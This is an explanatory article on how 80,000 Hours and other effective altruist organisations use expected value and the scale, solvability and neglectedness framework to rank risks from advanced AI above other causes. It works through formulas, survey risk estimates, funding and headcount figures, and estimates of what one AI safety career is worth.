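# How 80,000 Hours and effective altruist organisations use expected value to prioritise AI risk

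## How expected value becomes a formula for comparing problems

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where effort does the most good. Much of its work is cause prioritisation, which means comparing whole problems, such as malaria and AI risk, to decide where extra resources should go. Since April 2025 it has concentrated on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn roughly the range of tasks a human can. Its ranking, *Our list of the most pressing world problems*, puts risks from advanced AI at the top. The method behind the ranking began at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that started inside the charity evaluator GiveWell as "GiveWell Labs" and later operated as Open Philanthropy. 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?*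 names Open Philanthropy as the nonprofit's largest donor.

The reasoning starts from expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. 80,000 Hours' *Expected value* gives the example of a disaster rescue with a 10% chance of saving 100 people. Its expected value is 0.10 × 100 = 10 lives. Another rescue, with a 20% chance of saving 50 people, also has an expected value of 10 lives, so the two are about equally good bets, even though each would most likely save nobody. A 50% chance of saving 100 lives has a higher expected value than saving 10 for certain. The usual defence of this method is that choosing the highest expected value should produce the most value over many choices.

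80,000 Hours treats this as an ideal and warns against using it as a routine method. An explicit estimate can leave things out or get the structure of a situation wrong, and people who pick the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. So the organisation rarely puts numbers on the impact of particular careers. It mostly uses proxies, which are features that are easier to judge than expected value and tend to go along with it. A decent proxy has to reflect both how good the outcomes would be and how likely they are.

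80,000 Hours accepts that expected value has limits, even as an ideal. For example, a gamble with a 51% chance of making the world's future twice as valuable and a 49% chance of destroying the world has an expected value of 1.02 times the value of the world as it stands. Someone who strictly maximised expected value would take this gamble, but 80,000 Hours would refuse it. It also declines to endorse harmful careers merely because their expected value is positive.

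### Where the three factors came from

The main proxy for expected value when comparing problems combines three factors: importance (how big a problem is), tractability (how easily people can make progress on it) and neglectedness (how little others are doing about it). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, developed it around 2013, according to the entry *ITN framework* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

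The early version of this comparison used no arithmetic. In *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell (2013) announced that it would compare causes, having previously compared charities and then projects. For each cause, its staff would ask what the problem was, what anyone could do about it and who else was working on it. They wanted causes where philanthropic money and presence were unusually low relative to importance and tractability. A shallow investigation took about 20 hours, and GiveWell expected the answers to involve judgement calls.

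In December 2014, Cotton-Barratt published a formula in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*. It addressed a slightly different question, which was how to value research on a problem like nuclear fusion when nobody knows how much work a solution needs. Suppose the world has already spent *z* dollars on the problem. If a solution might take ten times that much or a thousand times, and no order of magnitude is much more likely than another, then the chance that the next dollar solves the problem is inversely proportional to *z*. This chance can be written as *k*/*z*, where *k* is a constant. If having the solution a year sooner is worth *B*, an extra dollar today is worth *kB*/*z*.

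Here *B* is the scale of the problem, 1/*z* is its neglectedness and *k* is its tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three factors, and took the match as some evidence that the informal version was robust. This evidence is fairly modest, because the 1/*z* term follows directly from the assumption about difficulty. The derivation does give a meaning to tractability, the factor nobody had known how to quantify.

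It also shows how much each guess matters. In a version that allows for other funders, the value of an extra dollar is roughly *pB* divided by the product of annual spending and ln(*y*/*z*), where *p* is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches *y*. For fusion, Cotton-Barratt guessed at annual spending of $5 billion, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. That gives 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22 of benefit per dollar. If the same 50% chance required 10,000 times the spending to date, the estimate would only halve, to about $11, because difficulty enters the formula through a logarithm. But a hundredfold error in the benefit would make the estimate wrong by a factor of 100. Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability may matter less than the other two factors, except where a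 problem is impossible or plainly out of reach for now.

### The formula, with an example

80,000 Hours turned this into a general tool and renamed the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. Its *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* aims to estimate the expected good done by one more unit of resources, such as a dollar or a year of someone's work. This is called marginal impact, as opposed to the average impact of everyone already contributing. Marginal impact is hard to estimate directly, so the framework splits it into three ratios.

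In a hypothetical example, solving a problem would save 1 million lives. There are 1,000 people working on it, and doubling that number would solve 10% of the problem.

| Factor | Ratio | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | good done ÷ % of the problem solved | 10,000 lives for each 1% solved |
| Solvability | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources | 0.1% solved for each 1% increase |
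| Neglectedness | % increase in resources ÷ extra person | 0.1% increase for each person |

When scale, solvability and neglectedness are multiplied together, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" cancel, leaving the good done per extra person. With example values of 10,000 lives, 0.1 and 0.1, each extra person saves 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 100 lives.

The figure of 100 lives per person is an average over the doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 people. The 1,000 newcomers save 100,000 lives in total, but those who arrive early find easier work than those who arrive late. Calculating how many lives the next person saves requires the shape of the curve. 80,000 Hours' *Why the problem you work on is the biggest driver* treats returns as approximately logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources solves about the same further amount of the problem. With *N* people at work, the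 lives saved beyond what the first 1,000 achieve are then 100,000 × log₂(*N*/1,000). The slope of that curve, 100,000 ÷ (*N* × ln 2), is the number of lives the next person saves, which is about 144 when 1,000 people are at work and 72 when 2,000 are.

The correction of 1.44 is the same for every problem with logarithmic returns, so leaving it out doesn't change how they rank. The *N* in the denominator can change the ranking, because it makes marginal impact inversely proportional to the resources already in place. If doubling the workforce would still solve 10% of the problem, the next person would save about 1,440 lives if 100 people were already working on it, but about 14 if 10,000 were. A field's headcount can therefore change the result as much as the size of the problem does.

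### Why returns might be logarithmic

The everyday argument that people take the best opportunities first shows that returns diminish, but not how fast. To derive logarithmic returns, Cotton-Barratt imagines a field of many separate problems whose difficulty ranges smoothly over several orders of magnitude and is largely unrelated to their benefits. There are then about as many problems of difficulty 100 as of difficulty 10, and solving the harder group takes ten times as much effort for the same total benefit. Each tenfold increase in cumulative effort therefore adds the same benefit as the previous one, and the same is true of each doubling.

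This does not require anybody to choose well. Cotton-Barratt also tried the case where researchers know nothing and work on every problem in parallel. In a spreadsheet model with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, going from 1,000 to 2,000 units of effort should halve the marginal return if the rule is exact. It fell by a factor of 1.4. With 200 problems, which cover a wider range of difficulty, it fell by 1.9. The approximation breaks down near the beginning and end of a field, and wherever one discovery dwarfs all the others. (It has to fail at the beginning, since a true logarithm would give the first person in an empty field unlimited impact.)

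*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) draws on data from drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research. Scannell reports that the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, before a modest rise broke the trend. Returns to drug research diminished, but a hundredfold fall fits a logarithm only if cumulative effort also grew about a hundredfold, and factors other than spending changed over those sixty years.

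How much a problem's neglectedness counts depends heavily on the curve assumed for returns to spending. According to *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* (2024), Open Philanthropy thinks of returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, which makes the value of the next dollar inversely proportional to total spending. In 2021, however, it modelled GiveWell's returns with a flatter curve, on which that value is inversely proportional to total spending raised to the power 0.375. All else equal, a cause with 100 times the money offers 1/100 of the marginal value on the logarithmic curve, but about 1/5.6 on the flatter one.

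### Adding up scores

Problems differ so widely that the raw ratios are awkward to handle. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and on factory farming at under $100 million, a gap of more than a thousandfold. It therefore scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, users add the scores instead of multiplying the ratios.

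A problem scores 0 for neglectedness if it receives $100 billion a year or has a million full-time staff, and 12 if it receives $100,000 a year or has one full-time worker. Solvability scores range from 0, if doubling the effort would solve 0.01% of the problem, to 8, if it would solve all of it. Scale scores go up to 16. One measure of scale is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health. Saving 10 million QALYs a year earns 10 points.

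The invented problem can be used to check the scores. Suppose its million lives are lost every year, and count each as about 33 QALYs, roughly the rubric's rate. Scale is then 33 million QALYs a year, which scores 11 points. If doubling the effort would solve 10% of the problem, that scores 6, and 1,000 workers score another 6, for a total of 23. 80,000 Hours equates 20 points with 100 QALYs a year per extra person, so 23 points means about 3,200 QALYs, or a little under 100 lives, which agrees with the long multiplication.

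They agree because the example has only one kind of benefit. Comparing health with human survival requires an exchange rate, and the rubric gives the same 14 points to a 1% reduction in the risk of extinction as to a billion QALYs a year. 80,000 Hours describes such trade-offs as extremely uncertain and sensitive to moral outlook, and they strongly affect the comparison once AI is on the list. Small scoring errors also have large effects. One worked example in the framework scores $10 billion of annual spending at 4, but the framework's own table gives 2, a tenfold difference.

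80,000 Hours allows a wide margin when it compares these scores. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking when two problems differ by 4 points or more, and regards a gap of 3 or less as closer to a tie. Three points is a factor of about 32, so a problem estimated to be thirty times better does not clearly rank higher.

Personal fit, meaning how well a particular person is likely to do in a particular field, adds 0 to 4 points to the score. Someone with no relevant skills or no motivation gets 0, a reasonable match gets 2, and a potential world leader gets 4. The full range represents a factor of 100, enough to overturn many rankings. 80,000 Hours describes advising someone who could take a senior post in international development or start at the bottom in emerging technology policy. The senior post seemed to allow about 100 times the contribution and was also a better fit, so 80,000 Hours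 advised choosing development over AI.

### Narrow problems and double counting

A scorer can change a problem's rank by defining it more broadly or narrowly. 80,000 Hours points out that "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. The distortion comes from comparing a hand-picked part of one problem with the whole of another, not from narrowness itself. If the invented problem is split into ten equal parts, each with 100,000 lives at stake and 100 workers, one more person still saves 100 lives, since scale falls tenfold while neglectedness rises tenfold. A scorer can also make the cruder error of counting the lives at stake in the whole problem but only the workers in one part, which here would inflate the result tenfold. To avoid this, 80,000 Hours insists on assessing scale and neglectedness together.

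Double counting happens most easily with solvability. The formula defines it as progress per *doubling* of resources, but 80,000 Hours' popular explanation describes tractability as how easy it is to make progress per *unit* of resources. In the example, one extra person solves 0.01% of the problem, and that figure already reflects the 1,000 people working on it. Multiplying it by neglectedness would count the problem's lack of crowding twice.

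Work that helps by accident is similarly difficult to account for. Much of the progress against ageing probably comes from general biomedical research, so counting only anti-ageing researchers makes the problem look more neglected than it is. 80,000 Hours still counts only deliberate effort, but corrects for the rest by lowering solvability, reasoning that doubling a small deliberate effort will add little to what others are already finding out. This correction is right in principle, but the scorer has to remember to make it, and solvability is the hardest factor to estimate.

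### Does neglectedness deserve its place?

The EA Forum entry lists dozens of critiques of the framework, and several single out neglectedness. One complaint is that if the middle terms cancel, they add no information, and any invented quantity could take their place in the numerator of one ratio and the denominator of the next. The formula also divides by zero when nobody works on a problem. Both objections are correct, but they do little to weaken the framework. It includes the middle terms because people can estimate them separately more easily than they can guess the final ratio, and 80,000 Hours avoids dividing by zero by assuming that at least $1 million goes to any problem, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

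A more serious complaint concerns problems that pay off only when the work is finished, such as developing a vaccine. If a vaccine needs a fixed amount of work, every hour contributes equally, so the number of people already working on it is no reason to stay away. Cotton-Barratt's model partly answers this. It covers such all-or-nothing problems, and returns still diminish because nobody knows how much work is needed. The longer a search has gone on without success, the less likely the next dollar is to end it. When the total cost is known, though, the critics are right that returns don't diminish. A comment on *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gives the example of a drug that costs $1 billion to create. If spending is $10 million a year, doubling it for a year covers another 1% of the cost. If spending is $100 million a year, doubling it covers another 10%.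 At the higher level of spending, neglectedness is a tenth as high and solvability is ten times as high, so an extra dollar is worth the same.

The formula works with constant returns, provided that its users re-estimate solvability each time. People go wrong when they hear that governments spend billions on climate change and mark it down without asking what another doubling of spending would achieve. Critics say they hear this often, and they argue that even a brief look at the actual opportunities in a field is better evidence than a count of the people in it. A crowded field may even be a good sign, if sensible people gravitate towards problems worth solving. 80,000 Hours partly agrees, saying that neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect the problem for bad reasons, for example because the victims are animals or future generations, who have no votes or money.

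The case for keeping the factor is that such bad reasons are common. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis and gets about 100 times the annual research funding, according to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*. Tuberculosis research therefore receives about a twelfth as much per death, so a donor would need some reason to think progress on tuberculosis is much harder before preferring cancer. Still, Coefficient Giving, which devised the three factors, now puts significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less on tractability. It says it will enter a crowded field if the problem is important enough.

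Returns can also increase. 80,000 Hours thinks this is more likely inside organisations than across whole problem areas, though it might happen in very small fields. Early work may reveal which later projects are worth doing, or persuade other funders that a field is respectable, so that the tenth person achieves more than the second. *Concave and convex altruism* (2022) explains that diminishing returns often favour spreading resources over many options, while increasing returns favour concentrating them. The EA Forum entry describes an alternative by William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder that replaces neglectedness with "leverage", a term for how existing work affects the cost-effectiveness of additional work. Existing work can raise or lower that cost-effectiveness, so a field that already has a thousand people in it may be a better place to go than an empty one.

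## The calculation that puts AI risk first

In its 2026 articles, 80,000 Hours argues for AI mostly in words, but it gives enough numbers to put through the formula.

### Scale

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. 80,000 Hours thinks AI could cause either if people lose control of highly capable systems, or if a small group uses them to seize power and keep it.

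80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates these stakes both with and without future generations. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, a 10% chance that everyone dies amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and lowering that chance by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. Counting future generations makes the stakes far larger. If the Earth stays habitable for another 100 million years, with one generation per century, extinction would prevent a million generations.

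If each of those generations were as large as today's and counted in full, scale would rise a millionfold, which is 12 points on 80,000 Hours' rubric. The rubric gives future generations much less weight than that. The 80 million present lives come to about 2.7 billion QALYs, at 33 each. The rubric equates a one-percentage-point cut in risk with a billion QALYs a year, which exceeds that total within three years and is about 37 times as large after a century, so the scores include some weight on future generations. 80,000 Hours thinks AI would plausibly stay near the top without that weight, as long as AGI is transformative and arrives as early as 2030.

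The other half of scale is the probability of disaster, and here the estimates differ widely.

| Who was asked | Event | Estimate | Scale score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 13.2 |
| AI domain experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 15.0 |
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or a comparable disaster from AI | Median of at least 5% | 15.4 |
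| 59 leaders in existential risk and AI safety, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | Median of 25% | 16 (the maximum) |

The 2022 figures come from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which AI experts debated superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led the 2023 survey. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (2026) cites both and adds that between a third and a half of the surveyed researchers put the risk at 10% or more.

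The tournament figures cover extinction alone, while the researchers' figure includes comparable disasters, which may explain part of the gap between 3% and 5%. The two groups in the tournament answered the same question and agreed that powerful AI was about 90% likely by 2100, so a difference in definition can't explain the eightfold gap between their estimates. The 2026 respondents were attending a summit on existential risk, so most had already decided that the danger was serious, and their estimate covers all causes of extinction.

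80,000 Hours expects that the tournament's forecasters would give higher estimates if they answered again, because of AI progress since 2022. This is plausible, but it's a guess. Benjamin Todd, the 80,000 Hours co-founder who wrote the guide chapter on ranking problems, thinks even 5% is too low.

### Neglectedness

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) has the most detailed headcount. McAleese listed organisations and estimated how many full-time staff at each worked on AI safety. The total was about 1,100 people, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. An equivalent count in 2022 gave 400.

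The count is rough, with errors in both directions. It mostly covers organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so it misses many academics who do similar research under another name. But it also includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where a researcher commented that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work, and it lists Apart Research twice. 80,000 Hours thinks the count of 1,100 is probably too low and estimates "a few thousand", which is about the staff of the Nature Conservancy, a large environmental charity. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the AI companies' own safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

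80,000 Hours assumes that $1 billion a year is spent on alignment (making AI systems act as intended) and control (preventing disaster if they don't). It chose an upper estimate to avoid exaggerating how neglected the problem is. The comparable figures are $10 billion for catastrophic pandemics and $100 billion for climate change. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of philanthropic funders, lists grants adding up to roughly $550 million for 2025, with some double counting.

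### Solvability

80,000 Hours has much less evidence that extra work helps. It argues generally that people are choosing to build these systems and so have some influence over the outcome. It also points to specific research projects, such as interpretability, which studies how AI models work internally and might one day reveal when they are lying. It doesn't expect any single project to solve the problem, but hopes that many small improvements will add up.

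None of this quantifies how much risk doubling the effort would remove. A malaria charity can compare death rates with and without its programme, but nobody can observe a fall in the probability of an event that happens at most once. 80,000 Hours says it is much harder to know whether one is making progress on AI risk than on global health, and acknowledges radical disagreement over what needs doing. In its scoring framework, it recommends filling such gaps with judgement, ideally from a survey of experts, but its 2026 articles cite no such survey for AI.

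The disagreement affects solvability directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that alignment is basically impossible with current methods and that the only answer is to stop building generally capable AI. Many people at AI companies expect to solve the problem in the normal course of development. If either camp is right, one more alignment researcher adds little. The score therefore depends on how likely it is that the truth lies in between, where the problem is solvable but only with a lot of additional research. (Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares could still campaign for a halt, but then solvability depends on politics.)

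### An illustrative score

The scores below are illustrative, not 80,000 Hours' own. Scale scores 16, on the assumption that solving the problem would remove a 10% existential risk. Solvability scores 4, on the assumption that doubling the effort would remove 1% of that risk. Robert Wiblin made the same 1% judgement in an early profile of AI risk for 80,000 Hours.

| Measure of neglectedness | Scale | Solvability | Neglectedness | Total | Cut in existential risk per extra person |
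|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 16 | 4 | 6 | 26 | 0.0001% |
| $1 billion a year | 16 | 4 | 4 | 24 | 0.00001% |

The first row is correct, since 10% × 1% ÷ 1,000 people is 0.0001%. But the total should be 24, because 80,000 Hours tells users to take the lower neglectedness score when headcount and spending disagree. The lower score reflects where most of the resources are.

The tenfold gap arises because the rubric counts one worker as $100,000 a year, while $1 billion divided among 1,000 people is $1 million each. Most of the gap disappears with less round numbers, since a workforce of 3,000 scores about 5 and spending of $550 million scores about 4.5.

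The other two inputs can change the total just as much. Using the superforecasters' 0.38% lowers it from 24 to about 21. The total would fall to 22 if doubling the effort removed only 0.1% of the risk, which the available evidence can't rule out.

### Is AI work 100 times as effective as global health work?

80,000 Hours estimates that work on the best global health programmes does about 100 times as much good as typical work on social issues in the US. It says AI work is "plausibly another 100 times more impactful again". Benjamin Todd, who also adapted the chapter as *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, explains the figure in a note.

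Todd starts from the formula, under which extra work on AI would be about 100 times as effective if the two problems were similar in scale, AI received 1% as many resources and returns were logarithmic. Assuming similar scale is reasonable at a 10% risk, even without counting future generations. A 10% risk means about 800 million expected deaths. Illnesses that are very cheap to prevent or manage kill about 10 million people a year in poorer countries, so they would take 80 years to cause that many deaths. At the superforecasters' 0.38% risk, the expected deaths from AI would equal about three years of deaths from those illnesses.

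From there, counting future generations raises the ratio. AI's lower tractability reduces it, as do general reasons to doubt extreme estimates, such as the tendency of the highest ones to be too high. Todd calls the net effect a difficult question and describes 100 as an attempt to balance these considerations. The final figure matches the starting one because Todd judged, without a calculation, that the adjustments roughly cancel.

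As a rough check, Todd supposes that 10,000 determined people could together lower the risk by one percentage point. Each would then save 8,000 present lives on average, perhaps 20 times as many as someone could save over a career by earning to give (taking a job in order to donate much of the income). Todd considers this a low estimate, but it relies on a more generous view of solvability than the illustration. Growing the field from 1,000 to 10,000 people takes about 3.3 doublings, so lowering a 10% risk by one percentage point means that each doubling removes about 3% of the risk, compared with 1% in the illustration.

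If a charity can save a child for $3,000, then $100,000, which the rubric treats as equivalent to one worker for a year, saves about 33 lives. On the illustrative scores, the extra person working on AI saves 800 present lives in expectation using the spending measure and 8,000 using the headcount measure, or 24 and 240 times as many. Todd's multiple of 100 falls between the two. With the superforecasters' risk estimate, however, the spending measure gives 30 lives, slightly fewer than the charity. All the AI figures assume that a single year of doubled effort would remove 1% of the risk. If it took ten years, the advantage would shrink tenfold.

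Changing one contested input can eliminate AI's lead over global health for someone who counts only people alive today, but someone who gives substantial weight to future generations can still put AI first with much lower estimates of risk and solvability.

80,000 Hours' statements about the size of the gap are hard to reconcile. Multiplying its two factors of 100 makes AI work 10,000 times as effective as typical work on US social issues. Yet on its ranking page, it says that the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable to work on as familiar causes like education in rich countries. If the best global health work is already 100 times as effective as work on those causes, AI work can be at most 10 times as effective as the best global health work. In its scoring framework, 80,000 Hours also warns that its scores can suggest 10,000-fold differences, and says it doesn't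 believe the real differences are that large.

### From the 2016 ranking to the 2025 strategy

The first list from 80,000 Hours, published in 2014, ranked global catastrophic risks, including AI, third. AI reached the top in 2016. That year, a DeepMind system beat a leading human Go player about eight years earlier than the philosopher Nick Bostrom had predicted. The 2016 scores rated AI over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, according to the reference site Effective Altruism Concepts. In 2022, Hilton set out the argument in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, then the organisation's longest problem profile.

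For most of this period, AI was first among several problems that 80,000 Hours actively covered. In April 2025 it decided to put its new effort into AGI. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three main reasons: AGI could arrive soon, there is a chance to influence it before laws and norms are settled, and the organisation is well placed to help people take that chance. It kept its existing articles online but said it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI.

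Two months later, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list. It also removed "meta" problems, such as building effective altruism and improving institutional decision-making, because they were hard to rank against the problems they were supposed to help solve. By 2026, 80,000 Hours described its top three problems as nearly tied: loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, and engineered pandemics.

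80,000 Hours rates the two AI problems as nearly tied, although it counts about 1,000 people working on alignment and control and only tens on concentration of power. That difference is worth between 2 and 4 points for neglectedness, which would make concentration of power 10 to 100 times as pressing if the two problems were equal in other respects. 80,000 Hours must therefore think that concentration of power is smaller in scale or harder to solve, or else be discounting the headcount. It has said that the problem might turn out to matter more than AI takeover, or might add little if people dealt with the other risks on its list.

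### Objections to the change of strategy

A high ranking for AI doesn't by itself mean that an organisation should cover little else. On the EA Forum, a commenter argued that 80,000 Hours was giving up a career service that covered many causes, and that newer projects couldn't quickly match its thirteen years of refinement, community trust and search ranking. The commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to launch its AI work under a separate name. Even if transformative AI were five years away, the world would still need specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics, including some who don't accept such short timelines.

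80,000 Hours replied that it had considered a separate website, but the main decision was how to use its existing staff and site, which didn't reflect the urgency it saw. Work on nuclear and biological risks would still qualify if it helped the transition to AGI go well. It conceded that it might reach fewer of its traditional readers, which could even reduce its impact on AI.

80,000 Hours also said in its announcement that the causes it was leaving would become more neglected. By its formula, that makes each additional adviser on those careers more valuable. The effect is probably too small to reverse the ranking, but it gives other organisations a reason to fill the gap, which 80,000 Hours encouraged them to do.

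Another commenter asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' reputation if AI levelled off at impressive but clearly non-transformative abilities. A staff member accepted that its credibility might suffer, and said a plateau would probably be worse for 80,000 Hours but better for the world. A third person pointed out that the worry is one-sided, since an organisation that correctly identified the biggest problem early would gain credibility.

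80,000 Hours has not said what would make it reverse the decision. It promised to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as new information about AI's likely path or about the organisation's ability to have an impact. It said its threshold for changing course would be reasonably high but did not specify it.

The original announcement referred to AGI by 2030. 80,000 Hours changed this premise to "within the next decade" after January 2026, because it now considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. Keeping the strategy is defensible, since a few more years may give new recruits more time to be useful. But 80,000 Hours hasn't said how much later it would have to expect AGI before reconsidering the strategy.

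### What more money does to the ranking

When Wiblin scored AI risk, work on it received about $10 million a year, which gave it 8 points for neglectedness. At $1 billion a year, it would get 4. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else has changed, an extra dollar at that level does a hundredth as much good as it did then. A thousandfold lead over global health would have shrunk to tenfold, unless the risk now looks larger or easier to reduce. 80,000 Hours accepts this principle and says it would have to move its top problems down the list if they became common priorities.

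Funding is still growing fast. The *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts about $1.8 billion in 2026, more than three times the 2025 total, with Coefficient Giving's share rising from $400 million to $1 billion. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, says that planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could lead to around $40 billion a year in new giving across all causes. A model in *AI safety philanthropic capital* puts the amount for AI safety, strictly defined, at $6.84 billion a year, with inflows jumping in 2028. Spending on that scale would score about 2.3 for neglectedness and lower the illustrative total from 24 to a little over 22.

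The workforce is growing more slowly. McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to technical staff numbers. When money is plentiful and suitable people are scarce, an extra dollar is worth less, but an extra worker may be worth more because more funding is available to support their work. The rule of taking the lower neglectedness score doesn't account for this because it treats workers and dollars as interchangeable. Many attendees at the 2026 summit saw talent, not funding, as the main constraint on AI safety. That favours careers over donations, at least until higher spending draws in more people.

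Growth has also been uneven across AI risks. Of the 59 summit attendees who shared their survey answers, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. As a group, the 59 leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, the risk that first put AI at the top of 80,000 Hours' list.

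## Estimating what one AI safety career is worth

Even if AI belongs at the top of the ranking, someone choosing a career still needs to know how much they would add by working on it. EA organisations have estimated this by dividing the lives at stake among the people trying to save them, and by asking employers how much money they would accept in place of a staff member.

### The 10,000-person estimate

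Todd's rough check for 80,000 Hours, described in the previous section, uses the first method. If 10,000 people cut the risk by 1%, they save 80 million lives, or 8,000 each. That is about 20 times the number Todd expects one person to save through a career of earning to give.

The donor in this comparison therefore saves about 400 lives. At $3,000 a life, that takes $1.2 million, or $30,000 a year for 40 years. The average US graduate earns about $77,000 a year before tax, according to 80,000 Hours' *3 evidence-based ways anyone can have a real impact*, so a typical graduate would have to give away almost 40% of their pay. Giving 10% would save about 100 lives. (An earlier edition of the guide, 80,000 Hours' *Which jobs help people the most?*, put this at about 40, which implies a higher cost per life.)

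People with high salaries can save many more lives. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* describes a couple, one of them a software engineer at Google, who gave about $2 million in 13 years, enough to save about 670 lives at $3,000 each. Some donors also get others to give. 80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?* describes an art dealer who founded a crowdfunding network that has raised over £20 million. So 400 lives is a reasonable benchmark for a committed donor with a good salary, but it is too high for most graduates and too low for a few.

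The AI result depends on what "1%" means. Todd's 80 million is 1% of the world's 8 billion people, which is correct if the chance that everyone dies falls by one percentage point, say from 10% to 9%. But lowering a risk by 1% can also mean removing a hundredth of it, which would take 10% to 9.9%. On that reading, the answer also depends on the initial risk. The table uses the 10%, 3% and 0.38% estimates from the previous section.

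| What 10,000 people achieve | Fall in risk (percentage points) | Lives saved per person | Multiple of the donor's 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the risk by one percentage point | 1 | 8,000 | 20 |
| Remove 1% of a 10% risk | 0.1 | 800 | 2 |
| Remove 1% of a 3% risk | 0.03 | 240 | 0.6 |
| Remove 1% of a 0.38% risk | 0.0038 | 30 | 0.08 |

These figures include only people alive now. Even in the last row, the AI worker would match the donor if counting future generations made preventing extinction 13 times as valuable.

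Todd's arithmetic is consistent, since the 80 million figure shows that he meant a percentage point. But that is a much larger reduction than 1% of the risk. The 10,000 people would have to remove a tenth of a 10% risk or a third of a 3% risk, and a 0.38% risk would be too small to reduce by that much. Todd gives no evidence that they could achieve this beyond finding it plausible. Wiblin's older judgement, that doubling the effort would remove 1% of the risk, gives a result in between. Growing the field from 1,000 people to 10,000 would then cut a 10% risk by about 0.33 percentage points, or roughly 2,600 lives for each of the 10,000 people.

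### Early and late joiners

Dividing by 10,000 gives an average, but someone deciding whether to join needs the marginal figure. 80,000 Hours tells readers they could be among the first 10,000 people in the field, where about 1,000 work on alignment and control today. If growth from 1,000 to 10,000 people produces the whole percentage point, with logarithmic returns, the next person to join would save about 35,000 lives and the 10,000th about 3,500.

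Those figures exclude any contribution from the first 1,000 people. If the same curve applies from the first person onward, most of the percentage point comes from people who have already joined, the next person saves about 8,700 lives, and the 10,000th saves about 870. So the average of 8,000 is a fair or even pessimistic guess for someone who joins now, but it could overstate a late joiner's contribution by a factor of nine.

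People in the same field also differ enormously in how much they reduce the risk. If a few research leaders and officials account for most of the reduction, a typical member of the 10,000 saves far fewer than 8,000 lives, regardless of when they join.

### Asking employers

Employers are worth asking because they see individual differences at first hand. In 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), leaders of EA organisations said how much money would just compensate them for a typical recent hire being unavailable, to them or anyone else, for three years. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) put nearly the same question to a similar group.

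In 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering for leaders of the movement's community-building organisations. The survey split the question into three parts.

| Survey | What the money would make up for | Junior hire (mean) | Senior hire (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Nobody can employ a recent hire for three years | $1.2 million | $7.6 million |
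| 2018 | Nobody can employ a recent hire for three years | $1.05 million | $7.4 million |
| 2024 | The role stays empty | $272,222 | $1.45 million |
| 2024 | The second choice takes the role instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| 2024 | A person with the same lifetime potential doesn't join the EA community | $2.04 million | $7.31 million |

The 2018 and 2024 figures come from different questions, so the drop between them doesn't mean that staff became less valuable. The earlier question was about losing someone the organisation had already found, vetted and trained, and who would then be barred from useful work anywhere else. An organisation deciding whether to hire still has to pay for the search and the training. 80,000 Hours said in 2018 that it had little confidence in the answers and advised readers not to change their views much because of them. Respondents had answered quickly,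 and some may have remembered the previous year's results.

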